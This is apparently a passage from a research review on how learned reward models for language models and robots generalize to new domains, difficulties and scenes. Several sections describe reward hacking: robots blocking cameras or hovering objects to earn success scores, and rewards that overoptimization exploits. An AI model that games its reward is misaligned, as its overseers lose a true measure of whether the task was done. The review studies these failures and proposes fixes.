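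| Transfer | Labeled domain only | Better of the two variants | DIAL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy | 62.1% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Clean to noisy text, accuracy | 67.1% | 65.3% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten examples to a full dataset, accuracy | 84.5% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short arguments to long essays, Pearson correlation | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.857 |
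| Short arguments to long essays, rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The language and noise tests used questions and answers from three Reddit forums. On translated text, DIAL matched an oracle with labels in both languages, which reached only 67.9%. But the researchers created the Korean, Thai and Chinese data by machine-translating the English posts, and the clean data by having a language model rewrite noisy posts in formal English. The two domains in each test therefore had the same content and preferences. Posts by Korean speakers might cover other topics, and their readers might like different answers.

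The test with ten examples involves no change of domain, because the labeled comparisons were a random sample from the same safety dataset as DIAL's 130,000 unlabeled examples. DIAL's accuracy depended on the sample, and was 85.2%, 96.5% and 94.3% with three different ones.

The essay test most resembles supervising work that takes a lot of effort to judge. The labeled texts were fragments of student arguments, 10 to 100 words long, and the new texts were whole essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL raised the Pearson correlation with human scores from 0.516 to 0.577, closing about 18% of the gap to the oracle's 0.857. The paper's abstract cites DIAL's rise in rank correlation from 0.508 to 0.556 as a gain, but the two language-modeling variants reached 0.562 and 0.558. The differences among the three methods are too small to rank them.

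### When the embeddings match but the reward is wrong

Wu and Choudhury also built a test with a known false cue. Each prompt lists five foods, four from one group and one from another, and the right answer is the odd one out. A reward model trained on lists of mostly fruit can learn to reward any answer that is not a fruit. That rule works for every labeled list but fails on lists of mostly vegetables. DIAL improved accuracy on the new group for all 20 pairs of food groups, raising the average from 31.8% to 55.9%, where guessing would score 20%.

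The paper describes a case in which DIAL could still fail. The labeled lists contain four fruits and a vegetable, and the new lists contain four vegetables and a fruit. If the data include one right and one wrong answer for each list, half the answers in each domain are fruits and half are vegetables. An embedding that records only whether the answer is a fruit then has the same distribution in both domains, so the critic cannot distinguish the domains. A reward for "not a fruit" is right for every labeled list and wrong for every new one.

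The same reversal of labels can occur with any invariant representation. Wu and Choudhury suggest making the new data more varied. If the new lists also included desserts and sauces, the share of fruits would differ between the domains, while a feature for "unlike the rest of the list" could still match. But without labels, developers would not know whether they had added enough variety.

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during RLHF, where training changes the policy's answers. After each round, they matched the embeddings of the policy's latest answers to those of the original comparisons. The task was to comply with harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a Python process, and refuse harmful ones. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on separate prompts. However, the test used just 227 training prompts, and the reward depended only on whether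 the policy complied or refused. For open-ended answers, matching could hide real progress, as it could for a robot that improves with practice.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The way a reward model computes its score also affects how it generalizes. An explicit reward model applies a linear head to the language model's representation of the whole answer, as DIAL does. An implicit reward model, the kind DPO trains, uses the probability of the answer:

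$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models. The table shows average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback, the dataset of general chatbot answers.

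| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same examples, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same examples, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code, RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Explicit models were more accurate when the wording or language changed, although they still lost 6 to 11 points. When the subject changed, implicit models did as well as or better than explicit models, which were barely better than guessing on one mathematics test. Models of both types trained on RewardMATH were close to guessing on general chat, so neither design compensated for narrow training data.

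A simpler experiment produced a much larger difference. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

The proposed cause is that implicit models depend more on the exact words. Suppose a language model answers "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 40%, "No" 10% and "Never" 10%. Training raises "Yes" to 70% and lowers "No" to 2%. If the underlying scores for "Sure" and "Never" stay fixed, those words split the remaining 28% in the same proportion as before, falling to 22.4% and 5.6%. Both are now at 56% of their original probability, so their implicit rewards are equal and the model hasn't learned which is better. An explicit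 model can learn to prefer "Sure" if it represents "Sure" similarly to "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove this result for one-word answers and fixed representations. With longer answers, an update can even lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one, which fits the 2% result. They also tested the idea that implicit models do badly because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. When the task was to find a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start, implicit models recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but generated none. The word-level explanation does not account for the implicit models' advantage on new subjects, which the researchers leave as an open question.

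Reward models can also give their judgments as generated text. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests verifiers that check translations of ordinary language into formal logic, and measures the chance that a verifier scores a correct translation above an incorrect one. A model with a reward head trained on final outcomes scored 76% on familiar data but only 51% to 58% on six unfamiliar styles of logic. The paper's best generative verifier scored 96% on familiar data and 64% to 96% on the unfamiliar styles. But generating text was not enough by itself, since a simpler generative version scored 60% on one unfamiliar style, where a reward-head model trained on individual steps scored 77%.

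### Labels from a stronger model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied trained policies rather than the accuracy of reward models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and with five methods that learn from preferences. Only two of those five, PPO and GRPO, use a separate reward model.

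The study covered three changes of domain: from Reddit posts to news articles for summarization, from engineering to cooking questions, and from cybercrime to violence for safety. One method fine-tuned the model on human-written text from the new domain before training it on preferences from the old one. Another, pseudo-labeling, had a larger "teacher" model answer each prompt from the new domain, then labeled that answer as better than the one in the dataset. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred Llama's summaries to human ones.

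| Method | Training data | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| DPO | Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| DPO | Fine-tuning on both, then Reddit preferences | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| DPO | Teacher's news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| GRPO | Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
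| GRPO | Teacher's news summaries | 87.2% | 80.2% |

DPO improved a lot on Reddit, but much of that gain did not carry over to news. GRPO had a much smaller gap between the domains, mainly because it did worse on Reddit.

Pseudo-labeling gave the highest win rates on news. To test whether this was only because the teacher wrote well, Karouzos and colleagues also had it summarize Reddit posts. Fine-tuning on those summaries raised the news win rate from 36.1% to 44.2%, far below the 83.4% from the teacher's news summaries. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on news. A tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it.

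The win rates probably overstate how much the model improved by human standards. Pseudo-labels always rank the teacher's summary above the human one, and the test then counts wins over human summaries. The judge is also a language model and may favor the kind of summary the teacher produces. On the engineering and cooking questions, however, the judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

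The safety results are the most relevant to learned rewards. A policy trained with GRPO, using a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons, gave safe answers to 43.9% of cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of prompts about violence. With teacher labels, the figures were 99.8% and 95.6%. Poor transfer cannot explain most of this difference, because the first policy was often unsafe even on cybercrime, where its reward model had labels.

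Pseudo-labeling also made the summaries more alike. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each article and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of their embeddings. Diversity was 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit, but only 0.07 to 0.08 for pseudo-labeled methods without reinforcement learning. GRPO with teacher labels kept diversity at 0.25. About 10% of the pseudo-labeled summaries followed a template that opens with "The article discusses", as did 10.5% of the teacher's summaries but only 0.2% of human summaries. The judge did not penalize the repetition because it scored each summary separately.

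The judge also missed some differences between domains. On cooking questions, models trained on engineering preferences seemed to transfer almost perfectly, although some of their answers treated cooking as a problem of heat and fat. When the researchers prompted the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style, the win rate of DPO trained on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the pseudo-labeled version rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

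### From easy problems to hard ones

Labels can also be unavailable because problems are too hard for people to judge. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a reward model trained on easy mathematics problems could supervise models on harder ones. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The models received solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3 but only the questions at levels 4 and 5.

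Their process reward models scored each step of a solution, and their outcome reward models scored the final answer. The researchers used these scores for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and one reaches 15 with a score of 0.9, a majority vote chooses 12 but a weighted vote chooses 15.

Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, especially on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the test set. The best majority vote by a model fine-tuned only on easy problems used 256 solutions and reached 46.0%. In programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs for each interview-level problem, which raised the share fully solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

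The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. These results are for models with 7 billion parameters, and a program generated the labels for the steps of easy solutions.

| Further training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy questions, checking final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all questions, with the process reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
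| Iterative DPO on easy questions, with the process reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO on all questions | 49.6% | 10.7% |

Judging from the accuracies, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so PPO with the process reward model raised the number of hard problems solved from about 39 to 42. Most of its gain came from easy problems. Iterative DPO solved fewer hard problems when its training included hard questions. Sun and colleagues emphasize that their best model beat an earlier one trained on every level, but it solved only five more problems (34.0% versus 33.0% overall).

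Later studies have had mixed results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions from the results of thousands of language models. Their formula, similar to Bradley-Terry's, gives a model of ability $\theta$ a $\sigma(\theta-b)$ chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty $b$. They then split each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. Transfer was best between neighboring groups and weakened as the difficulty gap grew, sometimes leaving a model worse than before fine-tuning. Human measures of difficulty often matched poorly with what was hard for the models, so "easy" and "hard" labels may not show how far a method has extrapolated.

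Like Kordi and colleagues, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested models that answer questions, not reward models. Training on easy instances of a task improved results on hard ones for every method except plain fine-tuning. Transfer was close to zero or negative when the same task appeared in another representation.

Reward models can score much lower on harder mathematics. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports results on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human experts labeled the steps of each solution. One widely used process reward model scored 47.9 on grade-school problems and 23.8 on the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, and another fell from 50.4 to 15.8. The paper's own model was trained only on MATH but beat a similar-sized competitor on both of the benchmark's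 olympiad-level sets. Easy tests can also hide differences between models. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), most process reward models did about equally well on grade-school problems, but one was clearly better than the rest on olympiad problems.

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two causes of such failures. The questions may be harder than those in the training data, or a different language model may write solution steps in an unfamiliar way. Showing the reward model similar questions improved its results.

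By 2026, researchers were combining learned rewards with other evidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes learned reward models as supplementing final-answer checks with partial credit or feedback on individual steps. Some systems train one verifier for both checkable and open-ended tasks, and a system called GRAM first trains on unlabeled prompts and answers. *VeriBound* (2026) addresses a related theoretical problem, how to limit a reward model's error when formal tools can label reasoning steps only in the tasks they can check. Easy-to-hard transfer is useful but partial, and the evidence for it is strongest when the task is to choose among answers that a model has already written.

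### What accuracy on fixed pairs can predict

Most tests of language reward models measure how often the model ranks two fixed answers correctly. Very low accuracy is a clear warning, as with the implicit models that ranked 2% of paraphrases correctly. High accuracy is most useful for reranking, because picking the top answer depends only on the order of the scores. Even then, the test pairs should come from the same policy and kind of prompt as the answers being reranked.

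Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between reward scores. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a political question. The initial policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user prefers the neutral answer. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the neutral answer's score minus the left-leaning answer's score.

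Both reward models have perfect accuracy on this pair, but they produce different policies. Scores of 1 and 2 give the neutral answer odds of $e/9$, so the trained policy chooses it 23% of the time. Scores of 0 and 3 give it odds of $e^3/9$, so the policy chooses it 69% of the time.

A less accurate reward model can train a better policy. Wang and colleagues prove that if scores must stay within a fixed range, the best scores are the maximum for answers above a certain quality and the minimum for those below it. For example, suppose four answers are equally likely before training and have true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 rank every pair correctly, and training on them gives an average true reward of 3.49. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3 leave half of the pairs tied, so their accuracy is only 75% if each tie counts as half right, but training on them gives an average true reward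 of 3.74.

These calculations assume that the designer knows the true reward of every answer. When the reward is learned, larger differences also train the policy more strongly to exploit the reward's errors, including errors on answers that the test pairs do not cover. Tien and colleagues' robots failed this way even though their reward models had high test accuracy.

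## Accuracy tests of robot reward models in unseen scenes and tasks

Many recent robot reward models are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Researchers usually test them the way they test language reward models, by comparing the models' scores for recorded attempts with human judgments.

### How a model scores a video

A reward model receives a written task, such as "pull the drawer out", and images from a video of the attempt. It gives either one score at the end or a score for every frame. Frame-by-frame scores give the robot earlier feedback, but few datasets contain such detailed labels.

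In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) use a single score from 1 to 5. A 1 means the final state shows no progress toward the goal, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement missed, and a 5 means every requirement is met. They chose this scale after comparing types of reward in simulation. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, and much better than those trained on a learned success-or-failure reward.

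"Unseen" can refer to a new object on a familiar table, a new room, a new task or a new robot body, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on another. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that reward models can overfit to appearance and give wrong scores to scenes that differ only in looks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that score the same attempt differently when someone rephrases the task.

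### Failures made from successful videos

A reward model needs to learn what failure looks like, but most public robot videos show successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues turned these into failures in two ways:

- **Changing the task.** In one video, a robot places a pepper in a pot on a stove. If the task is to put the pepper on a shelf, the same video shows only partial progress. If the task is to clean the pot, it shows none.
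- **Cutting the video short.** The task stays the same, but the video ends before the robot has finished.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to describe the videos, plan new tasks for scores of 1 to 4, and check the resulting labels. They also used RoboArena, a collection of human-scored robot trials that includes many natural failures. They fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples.

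The test set has 2,831 examples, each checked by one person, and shares no task descriptions with the training data. However, all the test videos come from collections that also supplied training videos. The test therefore measures generalization to new tasks on familiar robots, probably often in familiar scenes.

### How 22 models compared

Lee and colleagues measured each model's error as the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows seven of the 22 models. The overall figure is an average over 23 groups of videos, and the last three columns show how much the error varied among those groups.

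| Model | Overall | RoboArena | UCSD pick-and-place | Austin VIOLA household tasks | Two-armed towel handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.59 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 1.37 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.93 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
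| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 2.07 |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error, but it did worse than its base model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on household tasks and towel handling. The robot body alone doesn't explain the differences, because RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.20 on the household tasks and 0.40 on a set of pushing tasks, and both used a Franka arm. Engineers can't predict from overall error alone how well a model will score a particular job. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

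GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because it helped make the test. It checked the manufactured labels, and the human reviewers could see its reasoning when they accepted or rejected an example. It ranked fifth on RoboArena, where the scores originally came from human evaluators.

RoboArena is also the best evidence of how useful the manufactured failures were. Without them, the 4B model's overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.81 with them, 0.80 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's natural failures are too narrow to prepare a model for other robots. That is plausible, but the other groups' test failures were made by the same procedure as the training failures, so the experiment can't show whether manufactured failures help a model recognize real failures on those robots.

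### A physical check on accuracy

Lee and colleagues first compared reward models of varying accuracy on three simulated tasks to find out whether accuracy matters for training. Accuracy correlated with the trained policy's performance, with a coefficient of 0.83.

They then trained a physical WidowX arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to open a drawer. RoboReward's training data included neither the tasks nor the settings, but it did include thousands of examples with the same kind of arm. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

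| Reward used for training | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgment of success | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate model produced the better policy on both tasks. But the physical tests compared only two reward models on two tasks, so they don't show whether a small difference in benchmark error would affect the policy.

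Some of Gemini Robotics-ER's mistakes would be easy for a person to spot. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the first video, its description had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave a 5 when the robot was apparently still holding the monkey above the towel. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a similar problem with other vision-language rewards, which often detect success when the robot has picked up an object but not yet placed it. It addresses this by using a few demonstrations to improve the written instruction before training.

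### Learning from failures without scores

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces Robometer, a reward model that scores every frame of a video. For a successful demonstration, the progress label is the fraction of the video that has passed, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. This rule doesn't work for failed attempts because progress can fall as well as rise, as when a robot half folds a towel, drops it and starts again. Labeling every frame of these videos by hand would be expensive.

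Liang and colleagues therefore added comparisons between whole attempts. A failed attempt needs no score of its own if the researchers know that a demonstration of the same task is better. The model receives the task and two videos of eight frames each, and predicts which video shows the better attempt. The equal lengths keep it from using duration as a clue. There are three kinds of pairs:

- a better and a worse attempt at the same task, such as a demonstration and a failure
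- a video of the requested task and a video of a different task, which gets a progress label of 0 throughout
- a demonstration and a version that runs partly or entirely backward, like a robot undoing its work

When a robot later trains with Robometer, its reward comes from the progress score for a single video. Unlabeled failures never provide a target for that score and influence it only indirectly, because the progress and comparison predictions share most of their network.

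Robometer's training data contained more than a million videos from 21 robot bodies, including simulated robots, as well as videos of people. For the main test, the researchers recorded new attempts at three universities, in scenes that no model in the comparison had trained on. Some of the robot bodies were also new to Robometer.

Kendall's tau measures how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a value of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order. The table shows the effect of each part of the training, averaged over six groups of recordings.

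| Training | Correlation of score with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Final score for successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts also added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Training on comparisons improved the ranking even before the researchers added failed attempts. On one group of recordings, the model trained only on progress labels had a correlation with time of 0.91 but a ranking score of 0.08. It had learned how successful attempts unfold but barely distinguished them from failures.

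Removing the backward videos lowered the ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48, the largest drop from removing any one kind of pair. Robometer also detected the wrong task more accurately than poor work on the right one. Its direct comparisons were correct for 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks and 82.5% of pairs showing attempts of different quality.

RoboReward 4B and 8B scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the ranking test. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data scored 0.55, so much of Robometer's advantage came from its larger dataset. The comparison may understate RoboReward's ability, because it had learned to score whole attempts and Liang and colleagues applied it to individual frames. Even so, the 8B model's much lower error on its own benchmark did not lead to a higher ranking score in the new scenes.

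Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss rare kinds of failure, or problems that aren't yet visible, such as a weak grip. On a long coffee-making task, its progress score sometimes stalled or fell when the instruction was brief, but rose steadily when the instruction was detailed.

### Matching new objects to familiar ones

GIFT, the method from Amin and colleagues' art-supplies example, leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates the new scene into one the reward already covers. Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations of packing a paintbrush, and its reward is minus the distance in centimeters between the brush and the backpack. The robot now finds molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber.

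1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes and infers the intent, "pack art supplies".
2. The language model matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or marks it as a distractor. The clay becomes a paintbrush, and the other two objects become distractors.
3. The old reward function scores the translated scene. Positions don't change, so clay 5 cm from the backpack earns −5, just as a paintbrush would.

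The score for an attempt $\xi$ in the new scene is $R(f(\xi))$, where $f$ is the translation. Matching by appearance could have confused the paintbrush with the scrubber, and matching by name could have confused the paintbrush with the toothbrush.

The simulated tests covered four tasks and used more than 50 objects. The abstract calls all of these objects unseen, but the description of the experiments counts the training objects among them. The researchers measured how often the reward favored the attempt that a person would prefer. GIFT did 20% better than the next-best method on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% better on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with a language model that didn't know the intent.

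For the physical test, the researchers inferred the intent from demonstrations on a Franka arm, then scored sets of four possible movements, each with a different new object. GIFT scored packing the clay highest and, when the intent was to store valuables, putting away an iPhone. This shows that the reward could be used to choose sensibly among a few candidates, but the researchers did not train a policy on it.

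The language model was also given the names of the objects, so the tests don't show what happens if a camera system misidentifies one. Amin and colleagues' error bound limits the difference between GIFT's score and the old reward's score for the untranslated scene, but the old reward may be wrong there, which is why GIFT translates the scene. GIFT also assumes that the person still wants the same thing, so it can't adjust to a concept shift without new demonstrations.

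### Four kinds of reward in new simulated scenes

Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboScape-R*, compared rewards for training robots inside a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after each action. One of the four rewards was a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's state, which is privileged information. The others were learned:

- **Embedding reward:** an output added to the world model, trained to reproduce hand-designed rewards.
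- **Proxy reward:** a separate network that predicts the reward from images.
- **World-model reward:** a second world model generates a picture of the finished task from the written instruction. The robot earns more as its camera image comes to resemble that picture, plus a bonus when the first world model predicts that the task is done.

The researchers plotted each reward over a successful pick-and-place attempt in a new scene. The rule and the world-model reward gave sensible values, the embedding reward did worse, and the proxy reward did worst. They attribute the proxy's poor performance to not having been trained on the new scene. But the world model had not been trained on that scene either, so its advantage may come from the variety of its training data. A single successful attempt also can't show whether any of these rewards would score a failed attempt too highly.

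The policy results don't isolate the effect of the reward. OpenVLA, a robot policy, succeeded in an average of 87% of new-scene trials across four tasks after training in the world model, compared with 57% after training in an ordinary simulator with the rule. But it trained in several scenes in the world model and only one in the simulator. The rule still worked in the new scene, so the lower success rate was probably due to the narrower training.

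### What recorded attempts leave out

Recorded videos can show whether a reward model ranks attempts correctly and whether its scores are too high or too low, but only for the behavior in those videos. Two models with the same test error can lead to very different results, because training a robot with a model's rewards can make a rare error common.

Suppose one reward model is off by one point on 20 of 100 test videos, while another gives a score of 5 to five failed attempts that should have scored 1 and is right on the rest. Both have an average error of 0.2. But if a robot trained with the second model's rewards learns to repeat one of those overrated failures, the average error on its attempts rises to 4. The first model is safer, provided it makes no larger errors on new behavior.

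Most manufactured failures also differ from the attempts of a robot in training. They show a skilled demonstration that ends early, runs backward or belongs to another task. A robot trained on a flawed reward might instead learn to hold a toy just above the towel, because the reward model scores this as success and the robot gets no more reward for letting go.

Liang and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a physical robot with RoboReward 4B. The model frequently gave the maximum score when the robot had done something other than the task, such as picking up the wrong object. The high score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

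Researchers could make the tests more realistic by including attempts from policies trained with the reward model and having people label the highest-scoring ones. *CriticHack* (2026) evaluates visual rewards when policies are optimized against them.

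## Robots practicing where only a learned reward is available

A robot that practices with a learned reward does things that recorded videos don't show, including things the reward wrongly scores highly. Researchers saw such errors on physical robots years before the current reward models existed.

### Image classifiers that robots learned to fool

The simplest visual reward comes from an image classifier. A network learns from photographs to estimate the probability $p$ that an image shows a finished task, and the robot receives a reward of $\ln p$ at each step. The reward is −0.11 when $p=0.9$ and −4.6 when $p=0.01$.

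Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warned that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier. A robot might find, for example, that blocking the camera with its arm gives $p=0.9$. Their method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier, using the success examples as positives and the policy's attempts as negatives. If the robot keeps blocking the camera, the blocked view becomes a common negative example and its score falls. The paper on *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, compares this process to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them.

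Like S3G, VICE treats the robot's real successes as negatives. A classifier that separates them too well from the success examples gives the robot little guidance. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which uses the same kind of reward, makes the separation harder by cropping, shifting and blending the training images.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) also had a person label images during practice. At regular intervals, their system picked the highest-scoring image since the last question and asked the person whether it showed success. High-scoring images are worth checking because the policy is trained to reach them. Each task began with 80 images of success and took 1.5 to 4 hours of practice. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

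| Reward | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth | Shelving a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's attempts as negatives | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions to a person | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The person answered only 25 to 75 questions per task, about one for every 250 to 500 steps. The fixed classifier failed on every task even though the robot stayed in the same place, so practice alone was enough to cause these failures.

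Other researchers made similar repairs by hand. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019) uses the term "delusion" for undesired behavior that receives a high learned reward. When a policy exploited a delusion, a person annotated some of the affected episodes and the researchers retrained the reward model. They typically needed two or three rounds per task.

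### Counting the steps that remain

Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the success classifier with a model that predicts how many steps remain until the goal. They started with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on demonstrations to predict both this number and the demonstrator's action. Predicting the remaining steps requires no extra labeling because they can be counted from the demonstration. If a demonstration reaches its goal at step 80, then 50 steps remain at step 30.

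Let $d(o,g)$ be the average number of steps the model predicts between image $o$ and goal $g$. The reward for one step of practice is the drop in that number:

$$r_t = d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g).$$

When $d$ falls below a small threshold, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. One copy of the model stays frozen and computes the rewards, while another copy acts and learns.

Ghasemipour and colleagues plot the predictions for a simulated two-armed robot's attempt to push a peg into a socket. The table follows the events of that attempt but uses invented numbers and a threshold of 3.

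| Event | Predicted steps remaining | Reward since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt starts | 120 | |
| The peg is almost in | 10 | +110 |
| The robot drops the peg | 60 | −50 |
| It picks the peg up at a bad angle | 60 | 0 |
| It drops the peg again and can regrasp it properly | 40 | +20 |
| It starts to push the peg in | 8 | +32 |
| It knocks the socket out of its other gripper | 50 | −42 |

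The rewards add up to 70, the difference between the first and last predictions, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly dropping and retrieving the peg. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so losing 50 points by dropping the peg lowers the return of an action three steps earlier by about 36 points.

If $d$ is the demonstrators' true average, the reward equals $-0.1\,d(o_{t+1},g)$ plus potential shaping. The robot does best by moving quickly to situations from which the demonstrators would soon have finished, so it can become faster than they were. In a simple navigation test, the demonstrations detoured through five waypoints, but practice quickly produced nearly direct routes.

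However, one wrong prediction can affect both the reward and whether the attempt meets the success threshold. Suppose the model predicts two remaining steps when the peg is lying beside the socket. The robot earns a large reward for moving the peg there. It would lose that reward if it later moved the peg away, but the prediction meets the threshold, so the attempt ends and the robot keeps the reward.

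### Practice with new objects and new images

In the main physical test, robots followed written instructions to push blocks around a table, with one person looking after three or four robots. In about 20 hours, their success rate rose from 62–63% to 87–88%, an average of 1.25 percentage points per hour, or 0.3 to 0.4 points per robot-hour.

The researchers then replaced the blocks with a banana, which did not appear in any demonstration and tends to spin when pushed. Two robots improved from 63% to 85% in about eight hours, or 1.4 points per robot-hour. They learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. But the policy had already practiced with blocks, and the table and the type of instruction were familiar, so the main change for the reward model was the new object.

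In another test, the reward model learned from real tables and the robot practiced in a simulator, where the whole image looked different. The robot's success rate rose from 22% to 59%, about the same rate as a policy trained on 80% of the simulator's own demonstrations.

Pretraining made a large difference to the reward. In simulation, Ghasemipour and colleagues started every robot with the same kind of policy but computed rewards with three different models. PaLI, which was pretrained on images and text together, gave the best results. A version whose image and language parts were pretrained separately did worse, and a version with no pretraining barely helped when demonstrations were scarce. PaLI trained on 20% of the demonstrations produced better policies than the separately pretrained version trained on 80%. Because only the reward model changed, these differences show that reward quality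 affected what the robots learned.

Practice could also go on too long. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that success rates can fall after reaching a peak, and suggest that robots may overoptimize the reward. In simulation, the researchers stopped practice when the success rate leveled off, but an engineer needs to know whether attempts actually succeeded to apply that rule.

### Large Reward Models

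Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, also took labels from the timing of successful videos. They used 24 datasets of robots and people to train three reward models. The first predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal, the second scores progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third predicts whether the task is complete.

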